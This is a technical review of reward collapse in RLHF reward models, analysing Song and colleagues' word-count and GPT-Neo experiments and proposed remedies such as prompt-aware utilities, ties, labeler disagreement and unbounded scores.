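The public preference datasets of 2023 were a poor test of the theory because most had a single pair of completions for each prompt, and their labels were noisy. Song and colleagues therefore made their own dataset, in which the true quality of an answer is its number of words. They took questions from LongForm, a collection of questions with long answers, and cut each answer off at eight different lengths. Length determines the ranking, so the labels needed no annotators and contain no mistakes.

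Each question was randomly made open-ended or closed-ended. For an open-ended question, the eight lengths were spread almost evenly between 10 and 80 words. For a closed-ended one, most of the lengths were close to either 30 or 60 words, to imitate answers that are simply wrong or right. A sentence added to the prompt marked its type by asking either for an open-ended answer or for a short or long one. Because every prompt included its type, a collapse could not be explained by the reward model lacking that information.

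The dataset had 8,192 training questions and 16 test questions. The reward model was DeBERTa V3 Base, a small Microsoft language model that processes text but does not generate it. A sigmoid on its output kept every score between 0 and 1, as the theory assumes. Training lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly one pass over the data, so each step covered about eight questions and 230 pairs.

OpenAI also trained the InstructGPT reward model for one pass, and that model was far from fitting its labels. The model in this experiment could get much closer to the optimum in one pass because a single rule about answer length explains every label. Once it could compare lengths reliably, it could order the answers to new questions as well as those it had trained on.

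### What the theory predicts for eight answers

The table compares the ideal scores for each kind of question with the scores that maximize S(r) for n = 8. The ideal scores are word counts rescaled to run from 0 to 1, assuming evenly spaced lengths for the open-ended question and lengths of exactly 30 or 60 words for the closed-ended one. The paper does not list these numbers. The log z row again comes from the zeros of a Jacobi polynomial, and the −1/z and log-sigmoid rows come from solving numerically for the balance of forces.

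| | Scores for the eight answers, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ideal, open-ended question | 1, 0.86, 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14, 0 |
| Ideal, closed-ended question | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Linear utility | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Log-sigmoid, c = 4 | 1, 1, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0, 0 |
| log z | 1, 0.94, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.06, 0 |
| −1/z | 1, 0.88, 0.73, 0.58, 0.42, 0.27, 0.12, 0 |

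The linear utility is exactly right for the closed-ended question and −1/z is nearly right for the open-ended one, but each is badly wrong for the other kind. Under the linear utility, an open-ended answer of 50 words should score 1 and one of 40 words should score 0, although an 80-word answer scores no higher than the 50-word one. Under −1/z, the four short answers to a closed-ended question should range from 0 to 0.42 even if they differ by only a word or two, while the 30-word jump from the short answers to the long ones gets a gap of only 0.16.

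The utility functions log z and −1/z work only for positive gaps, but early in training a reward model puts many pairs in the wrong order. For such functions, Song and colleagues used a continuous extension in place of the part that fails, and they rescaled others. An extended function has a finite slope at zero and no longer rules out ties. The predictions for log z and −1/z still hold if the extension applies only to gaps smaller than any in the table, which are those below about 0.06 for log z and 0.12 for −1/z.

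### What happened

With each of the four utility functions, open-ended and closed-ended questions ended up with the same distribution of scores, on both the training questions and the 16 test questions. For both kinds of question, the linear utility produced scores at the two ends of the range, and −1/z produced evenly spread scores. When Song and colleagues instead chose the utility function by question type, the two distributions stayed different.

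Song and colleagues also tracked the scores during training with the log-sigmoid utility. The distributions for different prompts started out different and gradually converged. By the end, the curve of scores was flat over the first two answers and over the last two. Song and colleagues took this as confirmation that the log-sigmoid concentrates scores at 0 and 1.

The number of tied answers depends on the scale c, so it is a sharper test than they treat it as. With c = 1, the best scores for eight answers are approximately (1, 1, 1, 0.76, 0.24, 0, 0, 0), with three answers tied at each end. Having exactly two tied at each end requires c between about 1.8 and 4.7. The reported curve therefore agrees with the prediction for c = 4 and, if the model was close to its optimum, rules out the unscaled log-sigmoid that InstructGPT used.

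The flat ends are weaker evidence that the log-sigmoid behaves differently from log z. In the table, the two rows are nearly identical except for the second and seventh answers, where they differ by 0.06. The sigmoid on the output can also produce a flat end by itself. If the network's raw outputs for the two best answers were 4 and 6, their scores would be 0.982 and 0.998, which would look tied on a graph even though the network separated the answers clearly.

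### What the word-count experiment can show

This is a good test of the mechanism because the true reward is known, the two kinds of prompt differ in a known way, and only the utility function changes between runs. The linear and −1/z results are especially convincing because the theory predicts opposite shapes for them, and both appeared. If the network or the data had caused the collapse, changing the utility function should not have moved both kinds of prompt to the predicted shape.

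The collapse on test questions goes beyond the theory, which covers only the prompts a model trained on. It carries over here because a reward model that has learned to count words will treat a new LongForm question just like an old one. The test set is also very small, with sixteen questions, perhaps eight of each kind, all from the same dataset and cut by the same procedure.

Collapse should be weaker with real preferences than with word counts, because two labelers disagree on roughly a quarter of pairs. When a reward model cannot tell which of two similar answers a labeler would prefer, it does best to give them similar scores, which moves the distribution away from the one the theory predicts. Word counts rank every pair consistently, so this does not happen in the word-count experiment. The experiment shows that collapse happens when the model can learn the ranking almost perfectly,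 but not how much of it remains when the model cannot.

Real closed-ended prompts may also lack a consistent order among the wrong answers. In this dataset, a 31-word answer always ranks above a 29-word one, and the model can learn to give them different rewards. If a prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand, labelers may disagree about whether Auckland ranks above Christchurch.

### GPT-Neo and StackExchange

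The second experiment uses a real language model and human rankings. The reward model is GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. The data come from StackExchange, a network of mostly technical question-and-answer sites where users vote on the answers. Song and colleagues trained the model on 128 questions with five ranked answers each for 10 epochs, or passes through the data. They report that the reward distributions of different prompts converged, and present this as reward collapse in a language model.

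They adapted the code of StackLLaMA, a project by the AI company Hugging Face that trained Meta's LLaMA model to answer StackExchange questions. According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, the project inferred which of two answers users preferred from the answers' scores on the site, and trained its reward model by applying the log-sigmoid loss to the difference between the model's two raw outputs. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, a dataset built for this kind of training, pairs better-rated answers with worse-rated ones and keeps at most 10 pairs per question, the number that five answers with different ratings produce.

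For StackLLaMA, Hugging Face made one pass over 100,000 pairs. The GPT-Neo run made ten passes over at most 1,280 pairs, from 128 questions with 10 pairs each. A network with a million times as many parameters as training pairs can memorize the ranking of every answer, including rankings that depend on accidents such as which answer was posted first. The run is therefore much closer to the interpolating regime than ordinary practice is. That is reasonable for a test of the theory, but it is weak evidence about a reward model trained for one pass on a large dataset.

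It is unclear whether the scores were bounded. StackLLaMA's code has no sigmoid on the output, and the revised paper does not mention adding one. Without a bound, the log-sigmoid loss has no minimum, because widening the gaps between correctly ranked answers always reduces it. The prediction of a single best set of scores between 0 and 1 would then not apply, and any convergence would need another explanation. With a bound and the code's scale of c = 1, the predicted scores for five answers are (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), so the curves should show two answers tied at each end.

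The paper also does not specify whether its curves show training questions or new ones. If they show training questions, they describe the model's behavior on rankings it was trained on ten times. Convergence on new questions would be more surprising, and more relevant to reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores answers that were not in its training data.

The larger weakness is that the experiment does not compare open-ended and closed-ended questions. StackExchange has both. Some users want the one command that fixes an error, and others ask which of several designs is better. If Song and colleagues had separated them, they could have checked whether the two reward distributions started out different and became the same. The run shows that prompts from one source came to share a distribution, but not that the reward model lost a distinction it should have kept.

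Comparing the model's final scores with the vote counts could have provided a further check. Vote counts contain some information about how much better one answer is than another, which a ranking discards, and the comparison would show whether the model's scores reflect any of this information. Votes are an imperfect measure of quality, though, because early answers have more time to collect them.

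The GPT-Neo run removes one doubt about the word-count experiment by showing that convergence also occurs with ordinary text, with preferences that no simple rule explains, and in a model of the kind that developers use for reward modeling.

### Two versions of the paper

The first version of *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* appeared in May 2023, and a workshop version followed at ICML that summer. The October 2025 revision kept the word-count experiment and added the GPT-Neo experiment, but it dropped several things needed to check the results. It no longer includes the training details for DeBERTa, such as the sigmoid output and the number of steps, or the graph for the training questions, which are the ones the theory describes. It also omits the link to the code and a section that extended the method to datasets with only pairwise comparisons.

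The date of the GPT-Neo run is uncertain. In their workshop abstract, Song and colleagues mention experiments only in connection with their remedy, and do not mention a language model trained on StackExchange. But the abstract of the 2025 revision has the same wording, so some of the rewriting dates from 2023. GPT-Neo and the StackLLaMA code were both available by then, and a team starting in 2025 would probably have picked a newer model. The run may therefore date from 2023, two years before the revision that reports it.

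No independent rerun of either experiment is known, with or without the original code. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since the word-count experiment needs one pass of a small model over about 65,000 short texts and the GPT-Neo experiment has only 640 answers. Anyone repeating the first experiment could add labeling errors at a controlled rate and see how quickly the two kinds of question regain different reward distributions. The most useful additions to the second would be held-out questions and a stated bound on the scores.

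## Utility functions that depend on the prompt

Reward collapse happens because every prompt contributes the same function S to the total utility. Song and colleagues therefore propose replacing U with a prompt-aware utility U_x, which the developer picks to suit the prompt x. Closed-ended prompts get the linear utility, open-ended prompts get −1/z, and prompts that mix the two kinds get the log-sigmoid. The rankings don't change.

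### Two shapes from four completions

The total utility is still a sum with one term per prompt, so a flexible enough network can maximize each term separately, but the best scores now differ between prompts.

| Type of prompt | Utility function | Best scores for four completions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-ended | z | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Mixed | Log-sigmoid, c = 4 | 1, 0.697, 0.303, 0 |
| Open-ended | −1/z | 1, 0.681, 0.319, 0 |

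Four short stories now get evenly spread scores, while four answers to a factual question get only top and bottom scores. With only four completions, mixed prompts get almost the same scores as open-ended prompts. Their scores differ noticeably only in longer rankings, where the log-sigmoid gives several completions the top or bottom score.

The linear utility suits a factual question only when half of the answers are right. For example, a ranking of answers to "What is the capital of New Zealand?" might be Wellington, Auckland, Christchurch, Sydney. The utility is 3r_1 + r_2 − r_3 − 3r_4. Auckland's coefficient is positive, so maximizing the utility gives it the maximum reward of 1, the same as Wellington. The single log-sigmoid utility gave Auckland 0.697, which is closer to what a wrong answer should get.

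No other choice of U_x fixes this. A set of scores always has the same utility as its mirror image, so any function that made (1, 0, 0, 0) the best set would make (1, 1, 1, 0) equally good. Leaving out the comparisons between two wrong answers would fix it, because the linear utility would then be 3r_1 − r_2 − r_3 − r_4. But this changes the training data and requires knowing which answers are wrong.

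Prompts of the same type still share one reward distribution. For example, a prompt with one excellent story and three terrible ones gets the same four scores as a prompt whose stories decline steadily in quality.

### The test with word counts

Song and colleagues tested the remedy on the word-count dataset, using the linear utility for closed-ended questions and a version of −1/z for open-ended ones. The score curves for the two kinds of question moved apart during training and were also separate on the 16 test questions.

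The result confirms that the mechanism works when the types are known, but the experiment made them unusually easy to know. Song and colleagues assigned the types themselves, at random, so they knew each one and chose the right utility function every time. The reward model could identify the type from the sentence added to the prompt.

This second point matters because a utility function is used only in training. A finished reward model scores a new answer from the prompt and the answer alone. A user who asks for the capital of New Zealand doesn't add that the question is closed-ended, so the reward model must have learned to recognize closed-ended questions. The experiment couldn't test this because the type had nothing to do with the question itself. The closed-ended answers also clustered at two lengths in roughly equal numbers, which is the case the linear utility handles best.

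### The function that replaced −1/z

Because −1/z works only for pairs in the right order, Song and colleagues trained with

U(z) = −1/(z + 0.1) for gaps above zero, and U(z) = z − 10 for gaps below zero

The two parts meet at −10. Adding 0.1 hardly changes the target. For eight answers, the best scores become approximately (1, 0.91, 0.76, 0.59, 0.41, 0.24, 0.09, 0), each within about 0.03 of its value under −1/z.

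The slopes are a bigger problem. The slope of U determines how strongly training pushes on a pair, and here it is 100 for gaps just above zero and 1 for all negative gaps.

| Gap between the better and the worse answer | Slope of the replacement for −1/z | Slope of log-sigmoid, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (wrong order) | 1 | 3.5 |
| −0.05 (wrong order) | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

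The log-sigmoid pushes hardest on the pairs the model gets most wrong, while the replacement for −1/z pushes hardest on pairs that are already in the right order but close together. The replacement pushes a misordered pair about as hard as a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 0.9.

With clean labels, this mostly slows training. If the scores can move freely, the other answers to the same prompt also push a misordered pair of neighbors toward each other, and the pair eventually swaps. With noisy labels, the model can get stuck. Suppose 30% of labels favor the worse of two answers, and the model currently scores that answer slightly higher. Those labels widen the gap with a slope of 100, and the other 70% narrow it with a slope of 1. The worse answer's lead then grows to about 0.55. This can happen whenever more than about 1% of labels favor the worse answer.

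With an even split, the expected utility of a gap z between the two answers is half of −1/(z + 0.1) plus half of −z − 10, which is largest at z = 0.9. The model therefore does best by scoring either answer 0.9 above the other, whereas under the log-sigmoid the best gap is zero. The word-count labels contained no mistakes, so neither problem showed up in the experiment.

Using several utility functions also changes how much each prompt counts. An open-ended pair with a gap of 0.05 produces a gradient 44 times as large as any closed-ended pair under the linear utility. This doesn't matter in the interpolating regime, where the model fits both, but before that point the model will mostly learn from the open-ended prompts. Developers could correct for this by multiplying each U_x by a constant, which doesn't change its optimal scores.

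### Stopping early instead

A simpler remedy is to stop training before the scores converge. Song and colleagues considered this and rejected it because the stopping point is arbitrary and hard to choose.

In practice, developers already stop training early and have a rule for choosing when. Nvidia trained the Bradley-Terry reward model for its feedback dataset *HelpSteer3* (2025) for one epoch to avoid overfitting, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, although the dataset was small enough that a second epoch would have taken little extra compute. It saved the model every 10 steps and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons, which came at step 80 of 94.

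Some reward models gain from slightly longer training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, trained reward models from two base models for one, two and three epochs. Two epochs improved accuracy in some configurations. Three brought no strong benefit but occasionally helped a little, including on a set of questions with several equally right answers. Scores on that set should have fallen if longer training had forced large differences between the rewards for right answers.

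Using held-out loss to decide when to stop training makes the stopping point less arbitrary, but the loss measures how well the model predicts rankings, not the shape of the reward distributions. In the word-count experiment, collapse took only about one pass through the data, and the held-out loss would have given no reason to stop sooner because the model ranked new answers as well as old ones. Overfitting and collapse are separate problems, and a short training run prevents collapse only where preferences are hard to learn.

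Stopping early also doesn't produce the right distributions. The curves for different prompts in that experiment started out different because the network was untrained, so a model stopped before collapse keeps some of these accidental differences. A prompt-aware utility sets a target for each type of prompt, but it needs a label for every prompt. Stopping early requires nothing extra and also limits overfitting.

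### Finding out which type a prompt is

Existing prompt categories are a poor guide to whether a question has one right answer. OpenAI sorted the prompts for InstructGPT by use, and two of its categories were "open QA" and "closed QA". The examples that Ouyang and colleagues give show that the difference is whether the user supplies a text to answer from. "Who built the statue of liberty?" is open QA, while "What is the moral of the story?" is closed QA because the user supplies the story, although readers could reasonably give several answers.

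Many prompts also belong to both types. About 26% of the annotated prompts in OpenAI's reward-model training data contained explicit constraints, not counting safety constraints. If a prompt asks for a story of under 100 words, a response either meets the limit or doesn't, but the story's quality is a matter of degree. The log-sigmoid is supposed to handle such prompts, but its scores depend only on the ranking. Even if a labeler ranks the stories that break the limit last, the gap between their rewards and the others' will be no larger than their rank gives them.

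One way to get the labels is to ask people to rate how open-ended each prompt is, from −1 for a question with one right answer to 1 for a request to write freely. The rating can be used directly as the parameter s in the Beta((1+s)/2, (1+s)/2) family of distributions.

| Rating | Utility function | Best scores for four completions |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | z | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| −0.5 | √z | 1, 0.82, 0.18, 0 |
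| 0 | log z | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 |
| 0.5 | −1/√z | 1, 0.69, 0.31, 0 |
| 1 | −1/z | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 |

Nearly all of the change happens between −1 and 0. For short rankings, raters would not need to agree on whether a poem is more open-ended than an essay, but small disagreements about factual questions would matter. This is awkward because people use rating scales differently, and some avoid the ends.

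A language model can do the sorting more cheaply. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) had GPT-4 divide prompts into open-ended and closed-ended ones, using nearly the same definitions as Song and colleagues. It labeled "How can I make a good first impression?" open-ended and a question about the number of Fast and Furious films closed-ended. Kim and Seo checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with about 83%. Newer models would probably do better, but part of the disagreement arises because people draw the line in different places, as Kim and Seo acknowledge.

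The third way needs no judge. A developer samples several answers to a prompt and measures how much they vary, assuming that a question with one right answer produces similar answers. This can fail for hard questions, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time. The result also depends on which model supplies the samples. Kim and Seo measured the overlap among 10 sampled answers per prompt, and several of their trained models gave highly varied answers to both factual and open-ended prompts. A developer who sampled from one of those models would have labeled many factual questions as open-ended.

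### What a wrong label does

Suppose the question about New Zealand's capital gets the label "open-ended" and therefore the utility −1/z. Two of the four answers are "Wellington" and "The capital is Wellington", and the other two name Auckland and Sydney. The labeler slightly prefers the full sentence over the single word. The best scores are then 1 for the sentence, 0.681 for the single word, 0.319 for Auckland and 0 for Sydney.

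The two right answers differ by 0.319, and the worse right answer scores 0.362 above the better wrong one. During reinforcement learning, a language model that answers correctly would gain almost as much by switching to the preferred wording as another model would gain by changing its answer from Auckland to Wellington. With the right label, the scores would be (1, 1, 0, 0), and the wording would not affect the reward.

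The damage is worse if all four answers are right. The four scores do not change, so the least popular way of writing "Wellington" gets a 0. Even a correct label would not help, because the linear utility also gives two of the four right answers a 0.

The opposite mistake treats a request for a story as closed-ended. The second-best story then gets the same utility as the best, and the third gets the same utility as the worst, even if the second and third are close in quality. Training would reward a language model for getting into the top half, but not for improving after that. At the error rate that Kim and Seo found in 2024, about one prompt in six would get the wrong utility function.

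### Other rewards that depend on the prompt

Since 2023, several teams have made rewards depend on the prompt without changing the utility function of a reward model. Kim and Seo came closest to the original idea. They wrote a reward function by hand with two branches. For open-ended prompts, the reward is the product of the answer's length, the share of its three-word sequences that don't repeat, and its relevance to the prompt. For closed-ended prompts, similarity to a reference answer replaces length and relevance.

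They then trained language models on this reward with PPO. Without the branches, the models' answers varied too much, even on closed-ended questions. With the branches, answers became more consistent on closed-ended prompts and more varied on open-ended ones. This is evidence that using one rule for every prompt can do harm, but the rule was a hand-written formula that rewarded length, and the experiment did not use a ranking loss.

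The closed-ended branch also adds information by comparing the answer with a reference. A control experiment on the AlpacaFarm dataset helps separate the effect of this information from the effect of the prompt-dependent utility. It measured how well the trained models still performed on a set of standard language tasks.

| Reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Score on standard tasks |
|---|---|---|
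| No branches | 41.5 | 22.6 |
| Branches, random types | 34.8 | 28.4 |
| Branches, types from GPT-4 | 37.2 | 34.9 |

Branching raised the score on standard tasks by 12.3 points. Branching on random types accounts for 5.8 of these points, which presumably come from the reference answers or from rewarding length less often. The other 6.5 come from applying the right branch to each prompt. Branching lowered the win rate by about four points on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. Part of that loss may reflect the judge's bias toward long answers, which Kim and Seo also discuss.

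For questions with checkable answers, developers now often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that compares the result with the known answer. It gives every right answer a 1 and every wrong answer a 0, however many there are of each, so it produces the distribution that the linear utility only approximates. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares verifiers with reward models in reinforcement learning. When models were trained on math prompts, replacing the verifier with a reward model changed little on math or open-ended tasks. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended requests, models trained with a verifier scored 29.9 and 35.1, depending on the training prompts. Models trained with a reward model scored from 34.3 with math prompts to 61.2 with chat prompts, and the chat-trained model nearly matched the verifier-trained models on math and code. If spreading out the rewards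 did serious damage on closed-ended questions, the verifier should have had a clearer advantage there. The comparison doesn't measure reward distributions, though, so it is only indirect evidence.

Other methods adjust the loss for each pair of answers instead of each type of prompt. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also collects labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. The reward model must give the stronger preference at least as large a reward gap as the weaker one. The two preferences can come from different prompts, so a labeler could record that Wellington beats Auckland by more than one story beats another. This supplies some of the information a ranking leaves out about how strong each preference is, without dividing prompts into types. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) modifies direct preference optimization, which trains the language model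 on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It gives more weight to close pairs and less to pairs the model already separates well. It outperformed the standard method on summarizing Reddit posts, the only task in the study.

The most detailed approach is to write separate criteria for each prompt. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a rubric, or weighted list of criteria, for each of 13,000 training prompts before training began. Another language model wrote small programs to check explicit constraints such as a word limit. During training, a language model scored each answer on every criterion as 1 (yes), 0.5 (partly) or 0 (no), and also gave the answer an overall mark. The reward was a weighted average, from 0 to 1, of the rubric score, the overall mark and the share of checks the answer passed.

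Having a judge score each answer separately avoids the mechanism behind reward collapse. Four right answers can all score 1, and if only one of the four is right, it alone can score 1. This approach also handles a request for a story of under 100 words better than a mixed utility function can, because a program checks the word limit and a rubric covers the rest. On the RewardBench 2 questions with several equally right answers, the judge scored 88.6 with only an overall mark and 97.3 with the rubric added.

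Reinforcement learning also improved four language models by between 4.7 and 8.7 points on average over five benchmarks. For one of these models, training with the full reward added 9.6 points over three benchmarks, and training with Skywork, a released reward model, added 3.9. The full reward uses GPT-5's rubrics and a much larger judge than Skywork, which has 8 billion parameters, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the shape of the rewards. The quality of the rubrics also matters. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an open model as the rubric writer, the rubric-only score on questions with several right answers fell from 91.8 to 80.9.

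Nobody is known to have tested prompt-aware utilities at scale, and the only published evidence for them is the word-count experiment. One likely reason is that most public preference datasets contain pairs. With two completions, every utility function has the same best scores, so choosing U_x by type does not change the target. A serious test would need longer rankings of answers to real prompts, types assigned from the prompts alone, and a language model trained on the resulting scores. StackExchange could supply the rankings, since many of its questions have five or more answers with votes.

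## Disagreement, ties, unbounded scores and per-prompt offsets

The 2023 argument assumes complete rankings that never contradict one another, scores between 0 and 1, and comparisons only between completions to the same prompt. Real preference data and reward models depart from all of these conditions. Some departures make reward distributions differ across prompts again, even without a prompt-aware utility, while others only change the distribution that all prompts share.

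### Labelers who disagree

Suppose many people compare the same two completions and a share p of them prefer the first. With the log-sigmoid utility, a score gap of z between the two has an average utility of

p log σ(cz) + (1 − p) log σ(−cz)

The slope of this expression is c(p − σ(cz)), so the best gap is the one at which σ(cz) equals p:

z = (1/c) × log(p/(1 − p))

With c = 1, a pair on which 55% of people agree has a gap of 0.20, and a pair on which 95% agree has a gap of 2.94. The gap now measures how much people agree, which a single ranking can't show.

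Suppose 95% of people prefer Wellington to each of three wrong answers to the question about New Zealand's capital, and people split evenly between any two wrong answers. Suppose also that four stories are ranked so that each is preferred to the next 55% of the time. If the stories follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best scores with c = 1 are as follows.

| | Best scores for four completions |
|---|---|
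| Capital of New Zealand | 2.94, 0, 0, 0 |
| Four stories | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0 |

The two prompts have differently shaped reward distributions, and one range is about five times as wide as the other. This is close to what Song and colleagues want, and an ordinary log-sigmoid loss is enough to produce it.

With one label per pair, most of this information disappears. If a different person labels each of the six pairs of answers about the capital, Wellington wins all three of its comparisons about 86% of the time. The labels for the other three pairs are coin flips. Three times out of four they happen to form an order, such as Auckland, Christchurch, Sydney, and nothing in the data distinguishes that order from a real one. When the six labels form a full ranking, a model that fits them as well as it can gives the prompt the same scores as any other fully ranked prompt, which for c = 4 and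 scores between 0 and 1 are (1, 0.697, 0.303, 0).

The remaining quarter of the time, the three labels contradict one another, with Auckland beating Christchurch, Christchurch beating Sydney and Sydney beating Auckland. The gaps around such a cycle add up to zero, so under a strictly concave utility the best scores make all three gaps zero. If Wellington has won its own comparisons, the best scores are exactly (1, 0, 0, 0). Contradictory labels are therefore useful evidence that the wrong answers have no real order. A labeler who ranks all the completions can't produce a cycle, so collecting full rankings removes this evidence.

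Collecting repeated labels for each pair helps only if there are many of them. With 20 labels per pair, a pair with a true majority of 95% still comes out unanimous 36% of the time, and no finite reward gap minimizes the loss on a unanimous pair.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, show that preference datasets have far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each completion. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but a dataset of N completions grouped in pairs has only N/2. A completion therefore typically takes part in one comparison. They contrast this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. That data had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model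 took part in over 26,000 on average.

A reward model has to make up the difference by learning from similar completions. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a smooth function of a completion's embedding (the list of numbers by which a network represents it), a network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. This is the opposite of the interpolating regime. But the guarantee is weak for realistic embeddings. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the embedding's dimension and s depends on how regular the true reward is. With s = 2 and d = 1,000, halving the bound would take about 2^500 times as much data. Real reward models may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

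Disagreement also helps only when the utility function is curved. Under the linear utility, the average utility of a gap z is (2p − 1)z, so for any p above one half it is largest at the widest gap allowed. Majorities of 55% and 95% then produce the same gap.

### The pairwise extension in the first version

Song and colleagues dropped their section on pairwise comparisons from the main text of their revision. That section contains a theorem that if every completion has a true score, then completions with close true scores get close rewards.

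This contrasts with the result for full rankings, where two neighbors in the ranking get a fixed gap however similar they are. A short derivation for the log-sigmoid utility explains the difference. Suppose labelers compare all the pairs many times, and two completions have win rates that differ by at most δ against every rival and lie within δ of one half against each other. Their rewards are best when the pushes from all their comparisons balance. Changing a win rate by δ changes the push from that comparison by cδ, while moving a score by some distance changes the push by at least μ times that distance, where μ is the smallest curvature of U. The two rewards can therefore differ by at most

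cδ/μ

With c = 4 and scores between 0 and 1, μ is 0.28, so two completions whose win rates differ by one percentage point get rewards that differ by at most 0.14. The actual gap is about 0.01 when both win about half their comparisons. Under a full ranking, the rewards of the second and third of four completions would differ by 0.394 even if no labeler could reliably tell them apart.

The theorem restores some of what a ranking discards. It shows that close completions get close rewards, but not that very different completions get very different rewards. A reward model that gave every completion the same score would also give close rewards to close completions. The win rates keep a superb story well ahead of three dreadful ones.

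### Ties

A labeler who can't choose between two completions can mark them as tied. If the training data omits the tied pair, different prompts contribute different sets of comparisons, and the 2023 argument fails at the step that gives every prompt the same function S.

Suppose the labeler ranks Wellington first for the question about New Zealand's capital and marks the other three answers as tied. Three pairs remain, and Wellington is the better answer in each. Any increasing utility function U is largest when the score gaps in these pairs are as wide as possible, so the best scores are (1, 0, 0, 0). If two of the four answers are right, and the labeler ties the right answers with each other and the wrong answers with each other, four pairs remain. Each contains one right and one wrong answer, so the best scores are (1, 1, 0, 0). Both results hold for any scale c, whether or not U is concave.

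The table gives the best scores for every pattern of ties among four completions A, B, C and D, with the log-sigmoid utility and c = 4. The scores for the three-level patterns come from balancing slopes in the same way as for the full ranking.

| Labeler's judgment | Best scores |
|---|---|
| A > B > C > D | 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 |
| A > B > C = D | 1, 0.60, 0, 0 |
| A > B = C > D | 1, 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
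| A = B > C > D | 1, 1, 0.40, 0 |
| A > B = C = D | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A = B > C = D | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| A = B = C > D | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Allowing ties gives seven possible reward distributions instead of one. The distribution still depends only on the pattern of ties, so two prompts with the same pattern get the same scores. But for closed-ended prompts, the pattern now reflects how many answers are right, which is the information that matters most. Ties also cover a case that prompt-aware utilities miss, in which a labeler ties three dreadful stories below one superb one.

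Song and colleagues suggest partial rankings, in which the labeler orders only some of the completions. Letting labelers mark ties is a simple way to collect such rankings. Unlike choosing a utility function for each prompt, this doesn't require labeling the prompt's type or force half the answers to score 1.

InstructGPT's reward model had some protection against collapse from the start because Ouyang and colleagues trained it without the tied pairs. The method depends on labelers using ties. If a labeler breaks every tie by style, the model is again trained on a full ranking. If a labeler ties all four answers, the prompt contributes nothing, and the answers' scores depend on what the model has learned from other prompts. In a dataset with two completions per prompt, dropping a tie removes the whole prompt.

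Developers can also keep a tied pair and count it as half a win for each side. The pair's utility is then highest when the two scores are equal, which pulls them together. When scores lie between 0 and 1 and there are only two levels of quality, keeping tied pairs gives the same optimal scores as dropping them. Keeping them is safer when scores are unbounded, because dropping a tied pair lets its two scores drift apart.

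### Scores without a bound

Most reward models, including InstructGPT's, can output any real number. The log-sigmoid loss on perfectly ranked data then has no minimum, so the uniqueness argument does not apply.

Collapse can still occur when scores are unbounded, as the following derivation shows. The derivation is not a published result about reward models, and it covers only the simplest case, in which every completion has its own feature vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The score is the dot product of this vector and the model's weights, so training can change each score independently.

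A theorem about gradient descent, which Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018, covers this situation. When a linear model can order every training pair correctly, the weights under a logistic loss grow forever, but their direction settles down. It approaches the direction of the smallest weights that separate every pair by a margin of at least 1. With independent features, the size of the weights is the sum of the squared scores, so the problem for each prompt is

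minimize r_1² + ... + r_n², subject to r_i − r_j ≥ 1 whenever y_i ranks above y_j

The sum of the squared scores equals n times the squared average score plus 1/n times the sum of the squared gaps over all pairs. Completions k places apart in the ranking must have scores at least k apart. Spacing the scores one apart with an average of zero makes every gap exactly that wide, which minimizes the sum. For four completions, the scores are (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5), whether the prompt asks for a story or a fact.

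Removing the bound therefore changes the shape from the log-sigmoid's clusters at 0 and 1 to an even spread, but every prompt still has the same distribution. Training approaches this shape slowly. Late in training, each gap between neighbors grows like the logarithm of the training time t, and the middle gap among four completions stays about 0.29 smaller than the outer two. When the outer gaps reach 5, the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are about (1, 0.66, 0.34, 0), which is already close to even spacing.

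A gap of 5 is also roughly where training stalls. In *ECHO*, a study of ranking losses applied directly to language models, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) note that a logistic loss never completely stops widening a gap. But once the gap times the scale c reaches 5, the gradient on the pair is about 1% of its value at a gap of zero, so they treat a gap of 5/c as the practical stopping point.

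When scores must lie between 0 and 1, a small scale c therefore makes completions tie at 0 or 1, but without a bound it lets training push their scores further apart before the gradient fades.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, restores a finite optimum. In the same simple case, it subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared scores from each prompt's utility. The penalized utility is strictly concave, so it has one best set of scores, and the original argument applies again to every prompt with the same number of completions. The penalty also fixes the offset, since the best scores must average zero.

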